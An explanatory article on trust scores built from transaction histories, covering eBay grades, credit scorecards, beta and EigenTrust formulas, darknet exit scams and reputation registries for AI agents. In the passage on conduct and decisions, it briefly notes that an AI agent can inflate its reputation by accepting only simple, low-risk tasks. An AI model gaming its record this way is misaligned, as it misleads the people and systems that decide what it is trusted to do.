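# Trust scores built from transaction histories: how they work, how they are gamed, and whether they can be used to govern

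## What is a transaction-based trust score, and what would it mean to govern by one?

A trust score is a number computed from a party's past transactions to predict how that party will behave in the next one. Seller ratings on online marketplaces are trust scores, and so are the credit scores that lenders check before granting a loan. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007), in a survey of such systems, describe the basic idea as letting parties rate each other after a transaction and aggregating the ratings into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with the rated party. They add that this has "a natural side effect" of giving people a reason to behave well. A trust score does not have to use opinions; a credit score, for example, rests mainly on whether payments arrived on time.

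Some marketplaces and public agencies go further and use the score to decide what a party may do, such as what it can sell or how much it can borrow. Designers of markets for AI software propose the same for programs that buy and sell on their own. Whether this is safe depends on what goes into the score and what people will do to raise it once their income depends on it.

### The problem a score addresses

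When strangers trade, each knows things the other doesn't. In adverse selection, worse sellers or borrowers tend to crowd out better ones because the other side cannot tell them apart. For example, the owner of a faulty camera lens will gladly sell it at the price of an average lens, but the owner of a sound one will not. Moral hazard arises after the deal, when one side cannot watch the other's effort. A seller who already has the money may pack the lens carelessly or never post it.

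The economist George Akerlof analysed adverse selection in 1970, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a small model of it. Suppose a share λ of the goods is of low quality. Buyers would pay wL for a bad one and wH for a good one, but they cannot see which is which, so they pay at most the average, λwL + (1 − λ)wH. If owners of good items value them above that average, they keep them, and only the bad ones reach the market. As an invented example, suppose half of all used lenses have a fault, buyers would pay £100 for a faulty lens and £300 for a sound one, and owners of sound lenses won't sell for less than £250. The average is £200, so the sound lenses go unsold. A trust score helps by changing buyers' estimate of λ for a particular seller. Once they put the chance of a fault at one in four or lower, they will pay £250 and the trade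 goes ahead.

Lending has the same structure. Akerlof's example was India in the 1960s, where local moneylenders charged twice the interest rates charged in large cities. An outsider who tried to undercut them without knowing the local borrowers risked attracting the ones least likely to repay.

Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to separate after a default, since the default looks the same whichever of them caused it. *Identifying Information Asymmetries with a Consumer Credit Field Experiment* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) separated them through an experiment with a South African lender, which *Observing Unobservables* describes in more detail. The lender mailed 58,000 loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates, then gave some of the people who accepted a lower rate than the one they had agreed to. Comparing borrowers who accepted different offers but paid the same rate showed the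 effect of who chose to borrow, while comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates showed how the loan terms changed their behaviour. The experiment found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of adverse selection, so a score for this lender needed to give borrowers a reason to repay as well as sort applicants.

### A seller, a borrower and an AI agent

Marketplace sellers are the most familiar holders of trust scores. Under its *Seller standards policy*, eBay grades every seller on its British site once a month as Top Rated, Above Standard or Below Standard. The grade depends on how many orders the seller cancelled, how many complaints eBay had to settle against the seller and, for the top grade, how many parcels arrived late.

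A borrower's credit score comes from credit bureaus' files on loans, cards and repayments. Lenders use it to estimate the risk that an applicant they have never met will default. In the United States, it usually runs from 300 to 850.

The newest case is the AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without a person approving each step. Some agents sell services, such as translation, to other agents and take payment through x402, a protocol that settles the payment inside an ordinary web request. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that there were over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers keep jointly) by that October. Agents in these markets often have no information about each other, so ERC-8004, a standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed in 2025, provides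 public registries where clients can leave ratings.

### From conduct to decision

A party's conduct shows up in transactions, someone records the transactions, a formula turns the record into a score, and someone uses the score to decide how to treat the party. Every step can go wrong, as the case of a British eBay seller of camera equipment shows.

Suppose this seller packs badly but sells only lens caps and straps, which bad packing doesn't damage. The transactions look spotless, but they don't show whether a £900 lens would arrive intact. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that its own proposals have the same weakness, since an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

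eBay counts a tracked parcel as late if the delivery scan falls after the last estimated date and the carrier did not scan the parcel within the seller's dispatch time. If the parcel is untracked, eBay asks the buyer whether it was late, but only when the buyer leaves feedback, so a late parcel is not recorded if the buyer leaves none.

The formula adds its own distortions. eBay allows defects, meaning cancelled orders and unresolved complaints, in up to 2% of transactions. In two of its worked examples, each shop cancelled 25 of 1,000 orders, or 2.5%. The bike parts seller falls Below Standard because the cancellations affected 25 different buyers, while the fabric shop stays Above Standard because its cancellations affected only two. This rule sensibly stops one unlucky customer from skewing the grade, but it also hides a seller who repeatedly treats one or two customers badly. The rate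 also ignores the value of orders, so a cancelled £5 lens cap counts as much as a cancelled £900 lens.

Even a correct score can mislead people who act on it, because it describes past behavior. For a seller with fewer than 400 transactions in three months, eBay looks back a full year. Our lens seller may have fixed the packing in spring but still have the old complaints counted in autumn. A seller who became dishonest last week may still have the Top Rated badge. eBay reserves the right to step in at any time if it detects fraud, in effect admitting that the monthly grade cannot catch everything.

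### Informing, pricing and permitting

eBay puts this one record to three different uses. It displays Top Rated status in the seller's profile, where buyers can take it into account or ignore it. It may charge Below Standard sellers higher fees. And if a seller stays Below Standard for more than two consecutive months, it may restrict what the account can sell or stop the seller from registering a new one. The low grade itself is not information for buyers, who cannot see it, as eBay tells its Irish sellers. It is an instrument the company uses on sellers.

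Only the last of these uses, deciding what someone is allowed to do, is governance in the full sense. A governance signal is information an authority uses to set permissions, limits, sanctions or the intensity of supervision. A buyer who misreads a badge makes one bad purchase, and other buyers may judge differently. A seller who faces a higher fee can pay it and carry on. A banned seller does not have that option, and an error in the rule behind the ban affects everyone in the same position at once. The distinction is not sharp, because a fee can be high enough to work as a ban, and eBay, though a private company, holds the powers of an authority within its own market.

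American mortgage rules are a clearer example. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default on home loans. In 2010 its parent department, HUD, set credit-score cut-offs in *Mortgagee Letter 10-29*. Borrowers with a score of 580 or more qualify for maximum financing, those between 500 and 579 can borrow at most 90% of the property's value, and those below 500 cannot get an FHA-insured loan. HousingWire reported that the agency had never before used a minimum score to decide eligibility. People with too little credit history to score remained eligible for maximum financing under separate underwriting rules, so having no record could be better than having a poor one. According to *FHA Loans with 500 FICO Credit Score*, a guide from the mortgage firm Gustan Cho Associates, the thresholds still apply, and many lenders set stricter ones.

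For AI agents, governing by score is so far mostly a proposal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends "graduated authority," in which agents with low trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. An agent whose reputation suddenly falls loses access immediately. The framework reserves standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare, agents need permission for each task, with human approval where appropriate. This caution is justified because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, if the amount a buyer will pay rises with the seller's score, someone who can inflate the score can cause unlimited losses.

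### Four tests for a governance signal

A score used to decide permissions should predict conduct, give its holder a reason to behave well, cost more to fake than faking earns, and contain only errors that people can find and correct.

A score is predictive if parties with higher scores later cheat or fail less often in the kind of transaction the authority cares about. A good record of selling lens caps is weak grounds for lifting a limit on selling expensive lenses. A predictive score does not necessarily give people an incentive to behave well. A formula might predict default quite well from facts a borrower cannot change, which would give that borrower no reason to act differently. The South African lender tried to create an incentive by promising some customers better prices on future loans if they stayed in good standing.

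Suppose a cheat needs *k* false entries to raise a score, at a cost of *c* each, faces a probability *p* of detection, and loses *L* if caught. Faking pays when the gain *G* from the higher score exceeds *kc* + *pL*. Say that a seller can lift their grade with fifty sham purchases at £2 each, and that nobody checks, so *p* is zero. Faking then costs £100, which isn't worthwhile if the better grade brings in £80 of extra profit. If an authority then attaches a £5,000 line of credit to the same grade, faking becomes very profitable, although neither the formula nor the cost of an entry has changed. A score's past success in guiding buyers is therefore poor evidence that it will stay reliable when used to grant permissions. This is one reason for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong,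 Li and colleagues, 2026) advises designers of agent registries to make the cost of changing a score grow with the value the score controls.

To correct a score, its holder must be able to see the entries, dispute them and get the consequences reversed in time. eBay gives sellers 30 days to appeal a decision on a complaint, and it removes defects caused by abusive buyers or severe weather. But when a removal brings a seller back above the minimum standard, eBay changes the grade only at the next monthly evaluation, so a seller who wasn't at fault can still spend several weeks under restrictions.

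Xiong and colleagues use a somewhat different list for agent registries. They require comparable values, an average that no single entry can swing, feedback based on verifiable interactions, and a serious cost of manipulation. Most of these requirements concern how the score is produced. A score could meet all four and still predict nothing if past jobs are a poor guide to the next one.

### What an audit can check

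Auditing a transaction history means checking its entries against independent evidence, which the scored party does not control. The idea comes from accounting. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US public companies, and its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, covers what makes evidence sufficient and appropriate and what to do when it is inconsistent or of doubtful reliability. For a late parcel, the independent evidence is the carrier's scan, and for a loan it might be the bank's record of payments. Payments between AI agents leave a transaction hash, a unique identifier that anyone can look up on the public ledger. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the purpose of blockchain trust systems as making specific claims auditable, a more modest aim than making trust unnecessary.

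An audit of this kind exposes fabricated records, which are entries for transactions or opinions that never existed. If a client praises an agent's translation but an auditor can't find a matching payment or task, the auditor can strike out the rating. A staged transaction passes the same check because the payment really took place, even though it was arranged to raise a score. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues studied an underground market where online sellers hire people to make sham purchases. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, this practice is known as brushing. According to William & Mary, the university of one of the researchers, a seller recruits buyers through a job board, and they complete the order and then submit a glowing review.

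eBay counts only transactions where the buyer has paid, a rule that keeps out invented orders and does nothing about staged ones. Among its conditions for Top Rated status are 100 transactions and £1,000 in sales over a year. A seller who staged all of them with friends would get the £1,000 back, less fees and postage. To catch this, an auditor needs to know where the buyers' money came from and whether the same person stands behind both accounts. A transaction hash settles neither point, since it proves only that one wallet paid another.

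Knowing why someone made a payment does not always settle whether it is evidence that they can be trusted. A borrower may take out a small loan only to build a credit history, then repay every instalment on time. Those payments are still some evidence that the borrower can keep to a schedule. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the borrower would also repay a larger loan on time when they need the money and are not trying to build a record.

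## How is a score computed from a transaction history?

Most trust scores come from one of four kinds of formula: a percentage of good ratings, a statistical estimate of how often a party performs well, a table of points fitted to past loans, or an average of ratings weighted by each rater's own standing. Each depends on an assumption about how past transactions relate to the next one.

### Counts and percentages

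eBay lets buyers rate a purchase positive, neutral or negative, and derives two numbers from the ratings. One is a net feedback score, which adds a point for a positive rating, subtracts one for a negative and ignores neutrals. The other is the percentage of positive ratings:

percent positive = 100 × P / (P + N)

P and N are the numbers of positive and negative ratings. According to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, a guide for sellers, eBay counts only ratings from the last 12 months, leaves out neutral ratings and ignores repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week. In *FEEDBACK PERCENTAGE REVISION AFTER ONE YEAR*, a thread on eBay's British forum, one member explains to another that their score was 97.1% because only 34 of their 44 ratings counted.

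Leaving out neutral ratings can make a seller look better. The auction site Catawiki uses the same formula, and its *How is my feedback score calculated?* gives the example of a seller with 142 positive, 13 negative and 17 neutral ratings, who gets 91.6%. Including the neutral ratings in the total would lower the score to 82.6%.

The net score mostly rewards volume. A seller with 1,000 positive and 100 negative ratings has the same net score, 900, as one with 900 positives and no negatives. The percentage ignores volume, so 3 good ratings out of 3 and 300 out of 300 both come to 100%. But a seller who satisfies only 80% of buyers has about an even chance of getting three good ratings in a row (0.8³ = 0.51) and practically no chance of getting 300.

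eBay's *Seller ratings* page deals with this by showing the number of raters next to the username and telling buyers that more raters mean more assurance. Catawiki hides the percentage until a seller has five ratings. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, also keeps an agent's average score separate from the depth of its record, since a high score with little behind it may not attract the same demand.

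A plain average assumes that all ratings are on the same scale and deserve the same weight. The ERC-8004 registries for AI agents have a built-in average but no common units for ratings, as Xiong and colleagues point out. If nine clients rate an agent 4 out of 5 and a tenth rates it 90 out of 100, the average is 12.6, which is meaningless on either scale.

### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that takes account of how much evidence there is. They treat each party as having an unknown probability *p* of performing well in any one transaction. Before any evidence arrives, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the likelihood of each value is proportional to *p*^r × (1 − *p*)^s, a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. The score is the average of that distribution:

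score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to every record. A party with no history scores 0.5. A newcomer with 3 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 4/5, or 0.80, while a seller with 98 good and 2 bad scores 99/102, or 0.971. A simple percentage would rank the newcomer higher, at 100% against 98%. A seller with 300 good outcomes out of 300 scores 0.997, compared with the newcomer's 0.80, although both have perfect records.

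The score alone still doesn't show how precisely *p* has been estimated. Jøsang and Ismail's example, a record of 7 good outcomes and 1 bad one, scores 0.80, the same as the newcomer's 3 out of 3. But the longer record gives a more precise estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.16.

The model also assumes that *p* never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). If a camera seller hires a careless packer, *p* falls, and the longer the seller's good record, the longer the score takes to reflect the drop.

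### Letting old outcomes fade

Jøsang and Ismail discount old outcomes with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies both *r* and *s* by λ. With λ = 0.9, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. An endless run of successes would bring *r* to only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the score cannot exceed 11/12, or about 0.917. A failure at that point reduces *r* to 9 and raises *s* to 1, which cuts the score to 10/12, or 0.833. Without forgetting, a seller with 100 good outcomes and 1 bad one would still score 0.981.

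Forgetting lets the score react quickly to changes in behavior. One of Jøsang and Ismail's test cases is a party that performs well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, its score ends at 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. With λ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.14.

But the system discards a lot of evidence. When a whole history weighs no more than ten transactions, the score can hardly distinguish a seller who fails once in 100 orders from one who fails once in 30. The score is also volatile, since one accidental failure lowers an excellent seller's score as much as the first sign of fraud would. The seller then needs 24 successes in a row to get back to 0.91. A dishonest seller can recover the same way, with 24 small honest sales.

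*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a current scoring system for AI agents. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rates it from 0 to 1 afterwards. A rating has full weight if the agent used the item and half weight if the agent only inspected it. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, regardless of how many ratings follow.

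Cairn then pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5. If *n* is the total weight left after fading, its confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the score it reports is

c × (beta score) + (1 − c) × 0.5

An unrated tool gets 0.5 with zero confidence, so a caller can tell it from a tool that has scored 0.5 through mediocre performance. If a new tool's first rating is 0, its beta score is 1/3 and its confidence is 1/4. Cairn then reports 0.458, so a single malicious rater can do little damage.

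Three days is a short half-life. Under these formulas, a tool with 100 perfect ratings today scores 0.976. If nobody rates it again, its score drops to 0.66 after 15 days and 0.50 after 30, the same as a tool nobody has rated. Such fast decay may suit web services that break without notice, but it would be useless for scoring a borrower who takes out a loan every few years.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in simulations. Unreliable agents' scores were within 0.017, on average, of their actual success rates. False ratings did little harm while most raters were honest, but overwhelmed the system once honest raters lost their majority. The most important result for governance is that detection depended on how agents used the scores. When agents chose partners at random or in proportion to their scores, Cairn identified nearly all the agents that always gave wrong answers. When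 agents dealt only with partners above a cut-off, the F1 score, which is 1 when a system flags every bad agent and no others, fell to 0.07. It fell because the cut-off prevented the transactions that would have produced evidence against the bad agents.

### Credit scorecards

A lender can use records of thousands of finished loans to find which facts in the borrowers' files were associated with repayment. The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026), it became the industry standard by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated consumer lending.

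The method works with odds, meaning the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The lender first sorts each fact into bins, such as "no late payments" and "at least one late payment", and calculates a weight of evidence for each bin:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good borrowers in the bin / share of all bad borrowers in the bin)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid and 100 defaulted, so the overall odds of repayment are 9 to 1. The bin for borrowers with no late payments holds 720 of those who repaid and 40 of those who defaulted. That is 80% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones, so the bin's weight of evidence is ln(80/40), or 0.69. Its odds are 18 to 1, double the overall odds. The bin for borrowers with late payments holds the other 180 good borrowers and 60 bad ones, which gives odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of evidence of −1.10. When a lender uses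 many facts at once, the regression sets how much each one counts, so that two facts that carry mostly the same information do not both count in full.

The regression produces the logarithm of each applicant's odds, which the lender converts to a more convenient scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The lender sets the two constants by choosing the odds that one particular score stands for and the number of points that doubles the odds. Suppose 600 means 50 to 1 and 20 points double the odds, as in the default settings of *scaled.score*, a function for the programming language R. The factor is then 20/ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1. A score of 620 means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1. An applicant with a 5% chance of default has odds of 19 to 1 and scores 487.1 + 28.85 × ln 19, or about 572.

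On this scale, a borrower in the invented example scores 20 points above the average with no late payments and about 32 points below it with one or more. Because each bin has a fixed number of points, anyone with the table can add up a score by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes. The scale is a convention. According to *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025), lenders commonly want a new score to match the odds of the old one, to minimize disruption to their business.

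A lender that uses a scorecard assumes that new applicants will behave like past borrowers with similar files. It cannot fully check this, because it never sees how the people it turned down would have repaid.

The best-known American scores come from the company FICO. It publishes five categories of information and their approximate weights:

| Category | Weight | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
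| Payment history | 35% | How recent, severe and frequent late payments are; bankruptcies and debt collections |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and how much of the available credit is in use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, and the average age |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and newly opened accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | Range of credit types, such as cards, instalment loans and mortgages |

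The weights are only a guide, because the importance of any one fact depends on the rest of the file (FICO, 2026). Income is not used. Borrowers get a ranked list of the factors that most affected their score, but FICO does not publish the bins, the points or how they interact. Borrowers can learn that one recent late payment may hurt more than several old ones, but not by how many points. This secrecy makes the score harder to game, but it also prevents borrowers from checking the calculation, even though they can check the entries in their files.

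The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners, explains that banks choose their own scoring models and set cut-offs to match the risk they are willing to take, so the formula alone does not determine who gets a loan.

Machine learning can often predict default better than a scorecard, but its results are harder to explain to the person turned down. Kanziga and colleagues try to get both advantages by adding a machine-learned correction to an ordinary scorecard and measuring how much of each result comes from the correction. They tested this on survey data from four East African countries, predicting who had a bank account because the data did not include loan defaults. The share of people for whom the correction made up more than 30% of the result was 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in urban ones. If a lender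 used such a model, rural applicants would more often get a decision that nobody could fully explain from the scorecard alone.

### Weighting raters by their own standing

In a simple percentage, a liar's rating counts as much as anyone else's. Jøsang and Ismail suggest discounting each rating by the rater's own record. In their formula, a perfect rating counts as 0.5 of a good outcome if the rater has 3 good outcomes and no bad ones, and as 0.29 if the rater also has 3 bad ones. A rating from someone with no record has no effect.

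The raters' own standing depends on other people's ratings, so *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* solves for everyone's standing at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks in which some members sent out fake or damaged files.

Each member *i* counts its good downloads from member *j* and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative results to zero, then divides each result by the sum of its results for all members. This gives c_ij, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Because the shares add up to 1, no member can gain influence by handing out huge ratings.

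The system then updates every member's score, t, in repeated rounds:

new t_j = (1 − a) × (c_1j × t_1 + c_2j × t_2 + … ) + a × p_j

The sum in brackets gives more weight to trust from members with high scores. The last term gives a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers; p_j is *j*'s portion of that share, which is zero unless *j* is pre-trusted. The calculation treats a member who trusts nobody as trusting the pre-trusted members. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

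In a network of three people, Ann is pre-trusted, *a* is 0.2, and Ben and Cal give all their trust to each other. If Ann has never received a good file from either of them, her trust defaults to herself. She ends with a score of 1 and they end with 0, because neither receives any score from Ann to pass to the other.

Now suppose Ben sends Ann her only good file, so all her trust goes to him. Ann starts with a score of 1, and the first round gives her 0.2, Ben 0.8 and Cal 0. In the second round, Ben's trust moves on to Cal, and the scores become 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64. They settle at 0.20 for Ann, 0.44 for Ben and 0.36 for Cal. Cal outranks Ann despite never having sent her a good file. In a larger network, Ann would have dealt with many others, and if Ben had supplied one of her 100 good files, he would get only 1% of her trust.

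EigenTrust assumes that members who send good files also give honest ratings, which isn't true of Ben. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust worked well against colluders who always sent bad files. Only about 10% of downloads were bad, mostly because of honest members' mistakes. Without the pre-trusted members, the colluders' scores rose sharply. But Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later reported that EigenTrust does poorly against a coalition of two different kinds of malicious member. Ben and Cal form such a coalition, since Ben earns trust and Cal benefits from it.

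The scores are also purely relative. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average score falls as the network grows, and a score of 0.01 could belong to an excellent member or a mediocre one. An authority could not use fixed thresholds like the ones the FHA sets for credit scores.

### Choices that every formula has to make

Whatever the formula, someone has to decide what counts as success. Chard and colleagues studied 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had an AI model rate the agents' comments for qualities such as sound reasoning and good faith. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes they received (r = 0.03), so two scores built from the same activity can rank the same agents in unrelated ways.

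A score can give old data gradually less weight or drop it all at once. On eBay, a negative rating counts in full towards the percentage until it is a year old and then stops counting. In a FICO score, late payments matter less as they age, but a debt that went to a collection agency stays on the borrower's file for seven years even if the borrower pays it off.

Choosing a starting score for newcomers is harder. The beta model starts them at 0.5, so a seller with 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones, who scores 0.25, would gain by abandoning the account and opening a new one (an identity reset). Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can change identity. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, which removes the gain but would leave honest newcomers with no way to get a first transaction. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a 10% chance of choosing a member whose score is zero.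 FICO doesn't calculate a score until a person has at least one account that has been open for six months.

Weighting transactions by value can change a score substantially. Suppose the camera seller delivers 50 lens caps worth £5 each without trouble and then ruins a £900 lens. If every order counts equally, the beta score is 51/53, or 0.96. Jøsang and Ismail allow weighting by value, and if each £100 counts as one outcome, the good orders add up to 2.5 and the bad one to 9, for a score of 0.26. This weighting makes it harder to build a reputation on small sales, but it also lets one expensive accident outweigh years of good service.

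A score can also be global, meaning the same for everyone, or depend on who is asking. Jøsang and Ismail regard reputation as subjective, and their discounting can give two people different scores for the same seller. Kamvar and colleagues let members combine the global score with their own experience, so they can avoid someone who has treated them badly but serves everyone else well. eBay's percentage is the same for every buyer. An authority that applies one rule to everyone needs a global score.

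## When does a score keep its holder honest?

The incentive a score gives its holder to stay honest depends on how much a good record earns, how quickly a cheat can replace it, and how much there is to steal.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a seller with a good record earns *y* per period, while a newcomer earns a smaller amount, *x*, because buyers are wary. Cheating brings a one-off gain, *G*, on top of what honest service would have earned. It also ruins the record, so the seller opens a new account and earns *x* for *n* periods until buyers trust it as much as the old one. After that, the cheat earns the same as an honest seller. Honesty pays when

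G < (y − x) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) + S

Here δ is the discount factor, the present value of 1 received a period from now, and *S* is any stake the cheat forfeits.

With *y* = 10, *x* = 4, *n* = 5, δ = 0.95 and no stake, the loss from cheating is 6 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 + 0.77), or about 25.8. A single order that offers an extra gain of more than 25.8 is enough to tempt the seller. The loss changes a great deal with the circumstances:

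| Circumstances | Loss from cheating |
|---|---|
| Five periods as a newcomer | 25.8 |
| One period as a newcomer | 5.7 |
| Five periods, but only half of all cheating reaches the record | 12.9 |
| Five periods, with δ = 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Permanent exclusion from the market | 190 |

The discount factor, δ, includes the chance that the seller will leave the market anyway. Someone who expects to be arrested or to retire soon has a low δ, so a good record gives them little reason to behave. Anything that shortens the newcomer phase also weakens the incentive, such as ratings from the seller's own Sybil identities or the removal of bad entries from a borrower's credit file.

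### What a good record was worth on eBay

The condition requires buyers to pay more to sellers with good records. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested whether they do. An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a net feedback score above 2,000, opened seven new eBay accounts. The dealer paired similar lots and, at random, listed one of each pair under the established name and the other under a new one. All buyers received the same service.

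Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established account, though the 95% confidence interval ran from about 1% less to 19% more. Loyal customers may account for some of the difference, since people who had previously left feedback for the dealer were more common among the established account's bidders.

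At the median price of $14.99, the premium was $1.23 per lot. If a seller needed 200 sales to rebuild a record, losing it would cost about $246 before discounting, plus the profit on lots that went unsold. That amply protects someone buying a $15 lot of postcards, but not someone sending $1,000 for a rare one. Resnick and colleagues could not say whether the premium was large enough to deter cheating, because they did not know how much a seller could gain by cheating or how many sales it takes to build a new record. The new accounts collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings over twelve weeks without measurably narrowing the gap.

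The researchers then bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and buyers may have missed the complaints because the listing page showed only the net score.

Buyers had good reason to check sellers' records. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those who already had such a rating. According to Resnick and colleagues, other research found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. A penalty that depends on buyers' reactions works only if buyers notice the bad rating.

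In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortacsu followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. Later negative ratings did far less damage, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. One explanation is that sellers make less effort once they have a negative rating because they have less to protect. But a seller whose service was getting worse for some other reason would show the same pattern.

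Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received negative ratings at a higher rate just before leaving eBay than over their whole time there. This fits the honesty condition, because sellers who plan to leave no longer need their records. It could also mean bad ratings drove them out.

### Building up and then cheating

The loss of 25.8 in the example doesn't depend on the size of the orders that built the record. A seller can build a record by delivering lens caps and then use it to sell expensive lenses that never arrive. On eBay, a seller could build one without selling anything, because ratings received as a buyer counted towards the same score. In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu argued that good sellers have the most to gain from building a record through purchases, and found eBay data broadly consistent with this.

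Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, that mostly sell illegal drugs. Their buyers have almost nothing to rely on but a seller's record. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, analysed more than 1.5 million sales from 2013 to 2016. Only a small proportion received bad ratings, and sellers who got them lost sales and often left the market. Ratings therefore seem to have kept ordinary trade fairly honest without the courts.

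These markets also recommended escrow, in which the platform holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. But sellers with good reputations could often get buyers to "finalise early", or pay before delivery, so the most trusted sellers could steal the most.

One of them, an Australian who used the name EnterTheMatrix, sold drugs on Silk Road, the first large darknet market. The journalist Asher Moses reported that the seller had more than 99% positive feedback and ranked in the top 1% of sellers. In February 2013 the seller announced a one-day Valentine's sale, took the orders and disappeared. According to journalist Eileen Ormsby's *Red Pill, Blue Pill or No Pill?*, the seller had also persuaded five people to pay 86 bitcoins each, then worth over $2,000, for a guide to running a successful Silk Road business.

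Some customers couldn't understand why the seller would abandon such a profitable business. Others thought the seller was worried about the Australian police, a worry that would have lowered δ. The sale raised *G* at the same time. No single order had to be large, because a seller who plans to disappear can cheat on every open order at once. In the example above, 30 orders worth 1 each would be enough. An authority that sets limits by score therefore has to cap the total value of a seller's open orders as well as the value of each one.

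A seller can build the record quickly. The Daily Dot reported that tony76, another Silk Road seller, became the site's most popular in three months. According to Luckbox's *Darkest Markets*, tony76 is believed to have then cheated customers out of up to $250,000.

Escrow moves the temptation to cheat from the seller to the platform, which holds the payment. After the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, drug listings on a rival, Sheep Marketplace, rose from 4,358 to 8,457 in 13 days, and its owners then vanished with the money they held (Bhaskar and colleagues). Users of Evolution, later the largest market, put their losses at $12 million when it vanished (Gizmodo, *The Biggest Online Drug Market Just Vanished, Taking $12 Million With It*). US prosecutors accused the operators of Wall Street Market of taking about $11 million (Krebs on Security, 2019).

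Fear of the police may also explain some of these exits. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, the analysis firm TRM Labs suggests that the operator of Abacus fled after the authorities took down the previous market leader. But not all operators steal from their users when they are about to close. When Black Market Reloaded couldn't cope with the traffic it gained from Silk Road's closure, its operators announced the shutdown and gave users time to withdraw their money.

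### Why newcomers have to be treated worse

A cheat can avoid punishment by taking a new name, unless starting again is unpleasant. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honest newcomers lose as a result. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1; if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but can't tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

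If players had to keep their names, they could deter nearly all cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous period. If they can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats, but then a single accidental click would end all cooperation in the market.

A better solution is to impose dues on newcomers by letting established players sometimes cheat them, while newcomers still have to cooperate. Suppose α is 0.1 and established players cheat newcomers with probability *q*. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 1 now and returns next period as a newcomer. The cheat then has a 90% chance of meeting an established player and losing 2*q* on average, because with probability *q* the cheat gets −1 instead of 1. The cheat also gives up a 10% chance of meeting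 a newcomer and gaining *q* on average by cheating them. The total expected loss is 1.9*q*, but there is only a 90% chance that the cheat will still be in the market to suffer it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 0.9 × 1.9*q* is at least 1, so *q* has to be at least about 0.58.

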